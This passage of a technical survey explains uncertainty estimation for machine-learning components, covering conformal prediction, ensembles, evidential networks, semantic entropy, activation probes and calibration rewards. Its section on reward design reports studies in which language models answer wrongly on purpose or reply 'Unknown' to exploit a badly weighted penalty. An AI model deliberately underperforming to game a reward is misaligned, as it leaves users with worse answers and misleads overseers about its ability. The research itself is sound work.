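In sample 18, however, the network was wrong about a cluster of cells, and the range was too narrow to contain the true share. The wrapper gave high uncertainty to only some of the affected events. The researchers suggest that the calibration data were partly responsible, because events from the same donor are not independent. Even weak dependence can have a large effect. With about 69,500 events per donor and a correlation of 0.01 between errors, the design effect is about 700, and the 2.3 million events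 provide about as much information as 3,300 independent ones.

The researchers note that collecting independent events would require an unrealistic number of blood samples. Another option is to treat each donor as one observation and record the network's error rate for each of the 33 calibration donors. If a new donor comes from the same population, each of the 34 donors is equally likely to have the highest rate. The new donor therefore has a 1/34 (2.9%) chance of having the highest rate, however strongly the events within a donor depend on each other.

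### Conformal prediction for classes and numbers

Conformal prediction uses the same reasoning about ranks to produce a set of possible answers, or a range for a number, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. Developers choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly, and calculate it for the correct answer in every calibration case. With 999 cases and a target coverage of 90%, they take the 900th smallest score as the threshold. For a new case, they include every answer with a score no higher than the threshold.

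For a classifier, the score can be one minus the softmax score of the correct class. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.80. The set for a new image then contains every sign with a softmax score of at least 0.20. If the recogniser gives softmax scores of 0.55 to the 60 km/h sign, 0.30 to the 80 km/h sign and 0.10 to the 50 km/h sign, the set is {60, 80}.

The target coverage should be higher than the classifier's accuracy. The recogniser's first choice in the running example is right on 98% of images, so to bring coverage down to 90%, the method would return an empty set for some images. The developers could aim for 99.5% instead and use the 995th smallest score.

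When the component estimates a number, the simplest score is the absolute error. If the 900th smallest error in estimating the distance to a sign is 4 metres, an estimate of 40 metres becomes a range from 36 to 44 metres. Every range has the same width, whether the image is clear or foggy. To vary the width, developers can divide each error by its predicted size. If the predicted error is 1 metre for a clear image and 3 metres for a foggy one, and the 900th smallest ratio is 2.5, the ranges are ±2.5 and ±7.5 metres.

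Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer quantile regression, which trains a model with the pinball loss to predict lower and upper limits directly. The score is the distance from the true value to the nearest limit, counted as positive if the value falls outside the limits and negative if it falls inside. With predicted limits of 38 and 46 metres and a threshold of 1.2 metres, the final range is 36.8 to 47.2 metres. If the predicted limits are too wide, the threshold is negative and the range shrinks.

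The score can also be chosen to suit more complicated outputs. Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to runway detection, where a box that cuts off part of the runway can cause errors in the next step. One possible score is the furthest that the true box extends beyond the predicted one. Enlarging every predicted box by the threshold gives boxes that contain the whole runway at the chosen rate, provided the detector has found it.

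### Why the guarantee holds

The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent cases from the same distribution satisfy this condition. The developers must also fix the model and the score before using the calibration set.

Together with the new case, there are 1,000 scores. Assuming no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, because the cases are exchangeable. It is below the 900th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 900/1,000, or 90%. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when this happens.

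For *n* calibration cases and an allowed error rate *α*, the threshold is the score with rank

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The coverage is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α* and at most 1/(*n* + 1) higher. Ties can only raise it. If *k* is larger than *n*, no threshold exists and the set has to include every possible answer. Coverage of 90% therefore requires at least nine calibration cases, and 99% requires at least 99.

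The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model or the score. If the scores were random noise, the method would still reach 90% coverage by including enough answers at random, but the sets would be useless. *PCS-UQ* (2025) warns that an inaccurate model can produce unnecessarily large and often unstable sets, and that developers often neglect to check the model. The guarantee depends much more on exchangeability, so it does not apply in winter if the developers collect all their calibration images in summer.

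### Coverage on average and in each group

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. The threshold from any one calibration set may be slightly too high or too low. With 999 calibration cases, the actual coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 900 and 100. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points, so coverage is usually between 88% and 92%. Coverage is below 90% for almost half of all calibration sets. Developers who want more assurance can use the 916th smallest score as the threshold instead, which gives at least 90% coverage for about 96% of calibration sets.

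Coverage can vary much more between conditions. It can be far below 90% for images taken through a dirty lens, and the guarantee still holds if higher coverage in other conditions makes up for it. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input and still give useful ranges. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately in each group and reporting the lowest result.

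If developers define groups in advance, they can guarantee coverage within each group by calculating a separate threshold for it, but this requires more data. With only the 200 images taken through a dirty lens, the threshold is the 181st smallest score and the actual coverage is usually between 86% and 94%. Only 2% of images in normal operation are taken through a dirty lens, so developers would need to collect about 50,000 images to get 999 of them. They could instead collect more dirty-lens images deliberately, since each threshold uses only the images from its own group.

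Using one threshold for all conditions can also make the ranges too wide where the component works well, because large errors in poor conditions raise the shared threshold. RC Trust's *When calibration makes uncertainty look larger* (2026) reports on ConformaDecompose, a framework by Meltem Aksoy that traces how the calibration data affect the width of a range. The framework is meant to help distinguish unavoidable variation from uncertainty caused by combining cases that do not belong together in the calibration set. If the uncertainty comes from combining such cases, separate thresholds may narrow the ranges without changing the model.

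### How a conformal set differs from a wrapper's bound

A wrapper takes the component's answer as given and estimates how likely that answer is to be wrong. Conformal prediction fixes the error rate in advance and varies how many answers it returns to meet that rate. If the recogniser reads a 60 km/h sign in the rain, a wrapper might return "60, with a risk of at most 5.9%", while conformal prediction might return {60, 80}.

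The 90% coverage is an average over all sets, so the answer in a set with only one answer may be correct more or less than 90% of the time. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sets contain one sign and 200 contain several. If all 100 sets that miss the correct sign are among those 800, the single answers are wrong 12.5% of the time. Developers who need the failure rate of single answers have to measure it separately.

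The two guarantees also differ in how they account for chance variation in the calibration sample. For a single leaf, the wrapper's 95% bound is at least as high as the true failure rate for at least 95% of possible calibration sets, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage over those sets. Both guarantees depend on calibration data that represent the conditions of use, and both can fail if the cases are not independent. Neither applies to every individual case, because the wrapper bounds the average failure rate within a leaf and conformal coverage is an average over all cases or over a group.

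In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, a combination of the two adapted best to the difficulty of each case and came closest to equal coverage across cases. Whether a single answer or a set is more useful depends on what the system can do with it. A car that receives the set {60, 80} can drive at 60 km/h whichever sign is correct, but a program that updates a road map has to record one limit and needs an estimate of how likely that limit is to be wrong.

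## Models that report their own uncertainty

Wrappers and conformal prediction add an uncertainty estimate to a finished component from outside. Developers who train the component, or can read its probabilities, can instead get the estimate from the component itself. In the table, *N* is the number of networks they train or sample.

| Mechanism | Extra training | Passes per output | Source it mainly addresses |
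|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature scaling | One number | 1 | Model fit |
| Variance output | An extra output and a new loss | 1 | Input quality, if the training data vary in it |
| Gaussian process on the last layer | A new last layer | 1 | Scope compliance |
| Dropout sampling | Dropout during training | *N* | Model fit |
| Ensemble | *N* networks | *N* | Model fit, partly scope compliance |
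| Evidential network | A new output and a new loss | 1 | Scope compliance |

### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

A classifier calculates a score *z*ₖ, called a logit, for each class *k* and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The temperature *T* is normally 1. The simplest built-in uncertainty estimate is one minus the largest probability. If the sign recogniser's logits for three signs are 6, 3 and 1, the largest probability is 0.95 and the uncertainty is 0.05.

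If the model misclassifies such images more than 5% of the time, developers can raise the temperature *T*. They choose the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a calibration set. With *T* = 2, the same logits give a largest probability of 0.77 and an uncertainty of 23%. The sign with the highest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With two classes, the order of the images by uncertainty does not change either, and with more classes it usually changes little.

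Temperature scaling therefore improves calibration much more than discrimination. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), but its AUROC for detecting errors was no better than that of ordinary softmax scores. A single temperature also cannot correct a recogniser that is underconfident in clear daylight and overconfident when the lens is dirty.

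Softmax scores can be high for wrong answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong, with probabilities of 83% for "typewriter keyboard" and 88% for "stone wall". One reason is that softmax scores compare the known classes with each other and don't measure how closely an image resembles the training data. Suppose a model with one feature *x* gives class A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and all training values of *x* were between −3 and 3. The probability is 88% at *x* = 2 and rises to 99.995% at *x* = 10, although no training example was near *x* = 10.

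### Outputs that include a variance

When the output is a number, such as the distance to a sign, the network can return both a mean *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). Developers train both with the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, which, apart from a constant, is

loss = ½ ln *σ*²(*x*) + (*y* − *μ*(*x*))² / (2*σ*²(*x*)).

The fraction penalises errors that are large for the stated variance, and the logarithm penalises a variance that is larger than necessary. Suppose the squared error averages 4 m² on a certain kind of image. The expected loss is 2.00 with a variance of 1 m², 1.19 with 4 m² and 1.51 with 16 m². The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error, so the network can learn the variance without uncertainty labels. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 2 metres gives a 95% range of ±3.9 metres. Otherwise, developers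 can correct the range with conformal prediction.

According to Sicking and colleagues, most methods in which a network outputs its own uncertainty address aleatoric uncertainty. The network can learn to return a high variance in fog if it made large errors on foggy images during training. For a condition that never occurred in training, both the variance and the predicted distance are extrapolations. The variance can also be too low for new images taken in familiar conditions, because a network that fits its training data closely makes smaller errors on that data than on new images.

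### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process estimates the output for a new input from the known outputs of similar training inputs. Developers choose a function *k* that measures how similar two inputs are. The variance of the estimate at *x* is

*σ*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹**k**,

where **K** contains the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, **k** those between *x* and each training input, and *s*² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Suppose there is one training input without noise, and the similarity at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²/2). The variance is 0 at the training input, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Unlike a softmax score, the estimate becomes less certain away from the data.

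Exact calculation with a Gaussian process takes about eight times as long when the training set doubles. Distance between raw images is a poor measure of similarity, since moving a sign by a few pixels changes many pixel values. Developers therefore often put an approximate Gaussian process on a network's last layer, where distances depend on what the network has learned. However, the network may give an unfamiliar image nearly the same internal values as very different training images, and the Gaussian process would then report too little uncertainty. A version called SNGP constrains the network's layers to keep the internal values of different inputs apart.

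The constraint does not guarantee good detection. Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well each method distinguished original photographs from corrupted ones. DDU, which combines the same constraint with a measure of how common an image's internal values were in training, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. The best method used the Mahalanobis distance between internal values, but its developers had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one step stronger.

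### Bayesian networks and dropout sampling

Ordinary training produces one set of weights *θ*, although many other sets might fit the data about as well. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over weights given the training data *D*, and averages the predictions:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) *p*(*θ* | *D*) d*θ* ≈ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*ᵢ).

Nobody can calculate the exact distribution for a large network, so developers approximate it. The Laplace approximation centers a normal distribution on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit to the training data. SWAG fits a normal distribution to weights saved at several points during training.

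Dropout sampling is simpler. Dropout switches off randomly chosen internal values during training to make a network less dependent on any one of them. For dropout sampling, developers leave dropout on in operation, run the same image through the network *N* times and average the results. If the recogniser returns 60 km/h in 14 of 20 passes and 80 km/h in six, the classification is uncertain even if every pass gives its answer a high probability.

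The amount of disagreement depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developers choose, so it needs calibration like any other score. Twenty passes also take about 20 times as much computation as one, which can be a problem in a car that has to process 30 images per second.

### Ensembles

Developers build an ensemble by training several networks separately, usually from different random starting weights, and averaging their predictions. The networks tend to agree on an answer unless the training data leave it undetermined. Each added network increases the compute needed to train and run the ensemble.

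Several output modules on one shared network can replace most of the separate networks in an ensemble. Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, did this for networks that predict energies and forces in molecules. They trained each module on a different part of the data. In one test, they trained on simulations of a drug-like molecule at 300 kelvin and tested on simulations at 1,200 kelvin, where the molecule takes on more varied shapes. No large force error occurred where the modules closely agreed. The uncertainty estimates were almost as good as those from separate networks with nearly eight times as many parameters, but the separate networks predicted energies and forces more accurately.

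For energies, both the shared and the separate networks were overconfident about structures with large errors. Ensemble members often have the same biases, which do not show up as disagreement. Beck and colleagues corrected the overall level of disagreement by multiplying it by a factor *α*, where *α*² is the average of (error / disagreement)² on validation data. Modules trained on overlapping data needed a larger factor than modules trained on separate data. The factor cannot help when all members make the same error on a structure, because their disagreement is zero and stays zero when multiplied.

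### Splitting total uncertainty with entropy

With several networks, developers can calculate how much uncertainty comes from disagreement between them. The usual formula is

H[*y*|*x*] = E[H[*y*|*x*, *θ*]] + I[*y*; *θ*|*x*].

H is the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. H[*y*|*x*], the entropy of the members' averaged prediction, represents total uncertainty. E[H[*y*|*x*, *θ*]], the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, is meant to represent aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting the second from the first gives I[*y*; *θ*|*x*], the mutual information between answer and weights, which measures how much the members disagree and is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty.

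Suppose four members estimate the probability that a sign is a stop sign rather than some other sign.

| Members' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

When all members give 50%, the average is 50%, and the average and each member have an entropy of 1 bit. When two give 99% and two give 1%, the average is still 50%, but each member's entropy is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits of the average's entropy come from disagreement between the members.

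If the averages are calibrated, the system should treat both cases as equally risky. The split helps in deciding what to do next. A clearer image may help if all members give 50%, whereas more training data may help if they contradict each other. If all four give 99% and the sign is not a stop sign, both parts of the uncertainty are low even though the prediction is wrong.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance instead of entropy, because the entropy version lacks some properties that uncertainty measures should have. For one class, the total variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) plus the variance of *p* between members. In the example, the total is 0.25 + 0 when all members give 50%, and 0.01 + 0.24 when they contradict each other. The variance and entropy versions agree on these cases.

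### Whether the split works in practice

Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks. For every method, images with high aleatoric uncertainty also tended to have high epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that the two parts largely measure the same thing. The rank correlation between them was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

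Two unrelated methods, the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax scores and the Mahalanobis distance, separated the sources of uncertainty better. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.15. Aleatoric uncertainty was still hard to measure. Almost all methods had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with disagreement among the people who labelled the images.

The choice of method made little difference to error detection. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of ordinary softmax, so a team that only wants to rank outputs by risk should test softmax, which needs no extra computation, before building an ensemble. It should run the test on its own data, because on nine of thirteen tasks the methods ranked substantially differently on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images that researchers often use for such comparisons.

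*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why the aleatoric and epistemic parts depend on each other, which is that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the average probability of the less likely one is 2.5%. The total uncertainty is then 0.17 bits. With four members, the epistemic part is largest if three give that answer no chance and the fourth gives it 10%, which makes the epistemic part 0.05 bits and the aleatoric part 0.12. With 20 members, 19 can give it no chance while one gives it 50%, which makes the epistemic part 0.12 bits and the aleatoric part 0.05. The uncertainty in a small ensemble's confident predictions therefore looks mostly aleatoric, whatever its real source. The restriction applies only where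 the aleatoric part is at most 1/*N* bits, where *N* is the number of members, so adding members weakens it.

This matters more for larger networks, because they make more confident predictions. In tests on small images, Christensen and colleagues enlarged the networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest, and the aleatoric part was often better than the epistemic part at detecting images from classes missing in training. The researchers do not consider the restriction the only cause. A large network may also average over many smaller solutions internally, which would leave less disagreement between networks.

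Some newer designs train the two parts on different labels instead of deriving both from one formula. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one output to predict the model's error and another to predict how ambiguous the label is. On five data sets, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two outputs without making the predictions worse. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), an ensemble's variance was related to prediction errors, while a separate output trained on ambiguous examples was not. These results suggest that separation is possible, but it requires data that show which inputs are ambiguous, such as labels from several people. A car's developers could ask five people to label each sign, at about five times the labelling cost.

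### Evidential networks

An evidential network is meant to provide, in a single pass, the same information as an ensemble. It returns a positive number *α*ₖ for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. The predicted probability of class *k* is *α*ₖ/Σ*α*, and the sum Σ*α* serves as the amount of evidence. With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict 50%. The first makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible and has an epistemic part of 0.28 bits, while the second concentrates the distribution near 50%, which reduces the epistemic part to 0.007 bits.

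The amount of evidence should grow with the training data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a large class of these methods it does not. They showed that several training objectives with different justifications are equivalent, and that all of them train the network towards a fixed target:

*α*ₖ = 1 + *p*ₖ/*λ*,

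where *p*ₖ is the true probability of class *k* for the input and *λ* is a setting that the developers choose before training. If the true probabilities are 90% and 10% and *λ* is 0.01, the target is (91, 11), whether the training set contains a thousand images or a million. If *λ* is 0.1, the target is (10, 2).

Their experiments agreed with the proof. As the researchers added training data, test accuracy rose but the epistemic part stayed nearly constant. The aleatoric part changed with *λ*, although it should depend only on the data. Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, a task they can do well without measuring uncertainty correctly. According to Shen and colleagues, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reaches a related conclusion, that the learned uncertainty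 does not match a reference distribution.

Mucsányi and colleagues found that evidential networks on ImageNet were considerably better than other methods at ranking errors but classified fewer images correctly. The advantage disappeared when the researchers required the methods to have similar accuracy.

One reply to the criticism is to give the method a better foundation. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives its training objective from variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian calculations, and proves a bound on how well the model generalises. A variational derivation does not by itself answer the criticism, because one of the objectives that Shen and colleagues analysed already had one. Another reply is to claim less for the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on search results, accepts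 the criticism and uses evidential learning only as a practical approximation. It stops training early and rewards the model for spreading its probability, to keep the distribution from collapsing to a single point.

Shen and colleagues propose fixing this by training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to imitate their disagreement. In their tests, the resulting epistemic uncertainty did fall as the training data grew, and the method was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar inputs and errors. It needs only one network in operation, but training takes as much computation as training an ensemble, plus that for the final network.

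### Token probability and stated confidence in language models

Most of these methods are hard to apply to a language model. Liang and colleagues point out that developers can't estimate a distribution over the weights because there are too many of them and they are often inaccessible. Few organisations can train even two large models just to compare their answers. In practice, developers work with one set of weights and use the probabilities or text it produces.

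The probability that the model assigns to its whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, which developers can correct for by averaging over tokens. It also falls when the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer. If a model is certain that the capital is Paris but divides its probability equally between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each wording has a probability of at most 50%.

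Reasoning before answering distorts the probabilities in the other direction. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the average probability of the tokens in a model's final answer after it had written out its reasoning. The model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so it gave that answer a high probability whether or not it was right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the AUROC was 0.72, so the probabilities carried useful information about errors. But the ECE was 36 percentage points, because the probabilities greatly understated the risk of error.

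Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it works with models that are available only as an online service. The results vary widely. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.92 on trivia questions in Ilia and Aziz's study. In Damani and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.54 before further training and 0.50, no better than chance, after training that rewarded only correct answers. The model generates the number as text, and nothing in ordinary training ties it to how often the answers are correct.

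### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

Another approach is to generate several answers to the same question with some randomness and count how many agree. Counting exact matches would treat different wordings as disagreement. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning before it measures their spread:

1. Generate, for example, ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model usually makes this comparison.
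3. Calculate the share *P*(*c*) of answers in each group *c*.
4. Calculate the entropy −Σ *P*(*c*) log₂ *P*(*c*).

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. A model asked ten times for the price of the ball might answer "10 cents" three times, "$0.10" three times, "ten cents" twice and "5 cents" twice. The entropy of these wordings is 1.97 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives eight of 10 cents and two of 5 cents, which lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits.

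The correct answer is 5 cents. Grouping removed the irrelevant differences in wording, but it also made the model look more certain of a wrong answer. If all ten answers were 10 cents, agreement would be 100% and semantic entropy would be zero, the same as for an easy question the model always gets right. Drawing a thousand answers would not help, because more samples only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong distribution. This is why semantic entropy did no better than chance on the repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*.

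The entropy split also shows the problem. The samples all come from the same weights *θ*, like repeated draws from one member of an ensemble, so they show the spread of one network's predictions but provide no information about disagreement between networks.

A model's activations can contain information about its uncertainty that its text doesn't show. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, although its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Detecting such errors requires an activation probe trained on correct and wrong answers. A probe trained only to imitate semantic entropy would learn to assign low uncertainty to repeated errors.

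Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing their meanings adds to that. The extra computation is easier to justify for a short answer than for a long chain of reasoning. Checking an answer by asking a different model the same question takes less computation, but two models that learned from much the same text may repeat the same misconception.

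### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess can only help. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence *c* with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

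reward = *a* − (*c* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, the expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*, and it is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

The penalty alone would favor deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts. Its expected value at *c* = *p* is −*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.24 for an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero receives a penalty of zero.

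The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with relevant paragraphs removed, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other data sets.

| Estimate | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other data | ECE, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence, reward for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
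| Answer-token probability, reward for correctness only | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated confidence, reward with Brier penalty | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with the penalty (62.1%) as without it (63.0%). For a model trained on mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On the other data sets, the new reward still gave the best calibration of the four, but stated confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points. That gap is too large to use the stated confidence as a probability, so developers would need to recalibrate it for each kind of question.

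*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines which rewards keep a model from answering wrongly on purpose. To prevent this, the highest expected reward the model can get must never fall as its chance *p* of answering correctly rises. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks this rule. The expected reward becomes *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 50%. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random, which made some questions harder to answer.

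| Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² | −2*c*² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 + ln *c* | ln(1 − *c*) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *c* | *c* + ln(1 − *c*) | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

With the doubled penalty, the model's correct answers fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. It sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Declining hard questions can be useful, but here the threshold for declining was an accidental result of the penalty's size. On one set of mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero.

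Developers can instead choose the threshold. In a scheme by Kalai and colleagues, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being correct is above 75%. Tan and colleagues showed that adding up such schemes over many thresholds gives a reward that encourages a model to report its actual confidence. Giving every threshold the same weight produces the rewards in the last row of the table. A weight of 2(1 − *t*) produces Damani and colleagues' reward, which places less emphasis on high thresholds.

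The weights affect which errors in confidence the reward penalizes heavily. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 99% earns −0.98 under Damani and colleagues' reward and −3.6 under equal weights. A developer who fears overconfidence more than excessive caution might prefer equal weights. In one experiment, however, accuracy on easy problems from a mathematics data set was 33% with equal weights, compared with 53% when the reward depended only on correctness.

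These experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the figures apply to much larger ones. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach from one answer to a distribution over several. That would suit a question with two plausible readings, since a single answer with a single confidence estimate would address only one of them.

### How often current models guess

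The simplest way for a model to report uncertainty is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

The rates differ widely between leading models. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%, both at high effort. The firm measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort.

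A model that knows more facts does not necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which is correct answers minus wrong answers, with no penalty for refusals.

The hallucination rate differs from the probability that a given answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers 66% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50%. It gives wrong answers to half of the remaining 34%, or 17% of all questions. Per 100 questions, it gives 83 answers, of which 17, or about 20%, are wrong. A model that answers only 20% correctly and has a hallucination rate of 10% gives wrong answers to 8% of all questions, but these make up 29% of the answers it gives. Users who see only the answers would find the second model less reliable, even though it guesses much less often when it does not know.

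## Probes on a model's internal activations

An activation probe estimates the probability of failure from a model's internal values, so it may detect errors that the model makes consistently and that its output does not reveal.

### How developers build a probe

A language model represents each token of a text as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it based on the token and the tokens before it. The vector after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer and position. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers, and each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers. The model converts the hidden state after the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

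Most probes are logistic regressions. For a hidden state **h**, the estimate is

*u*(**h**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))) ≈ P(failure | **h**),

where **w** contains one weight for each number in **h**, and *b* is a constant. If **w** · **h** + *b* is −2, the uncertainty is 12%, and if it is 0, the uncertainty is 50%. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states along which uncertainty rises.

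Developers build a probe in six steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers, and label each output as correct or failed.
2. Save the hidden state at one position, such as the last token of the question or of the answer, for several layers.
3. Fit **w** and *b* by minimising the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty on large weights.
4. Choose the layer and the size of the penalty on data kept apart from the test set.
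5. Calibrate the estimates on a calibration set, for example with temperature scaling.
6. Test the probe on new questions of the same kind, and then on other tasks.

The penalty is important because a probe often has more weights than training cases. With 2,560 weights and 355 cases, a logistic regression without a penalty can almost always separate the two labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

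A probe on the last token of the question gives an estimate before the model writes anything, so the system can pass a hard question to a stronger model without generating an answer first. A probe at the end of the answer is often better at telling wrong answers from right ones. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) trained both kinds of probe on easy questions. On hard science questions, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.56 before the answer and 0.74 after it.

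The model already computes its hidden states, so a probe adds only a few thousand multiplications to a single pass, whereas semantic entropy requires several sampled answers. However, developers need labelled outputs and access to the model's internal values, which rules out most models offered only as an online service.

### From P(IK) to semantic entropy probes

Hager and colleagues trace the method to Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced a probe called P(IK), for "I know", in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The probe estimates the probability that the model knows the answer to a question.

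In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues trained a linear probe without correctness labels. They sampled several answers to each training question, calculated the semantic entropy, and trained the probe to predict it from a hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs no sampling. They also found a useful signal in the hidden state immediately after the question, before the model answers. Like semantic entropy, such a probe misses errors that the model repeats across samples. Most of the recent probes described below predict correctness directly.

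### Predicting whether code will work

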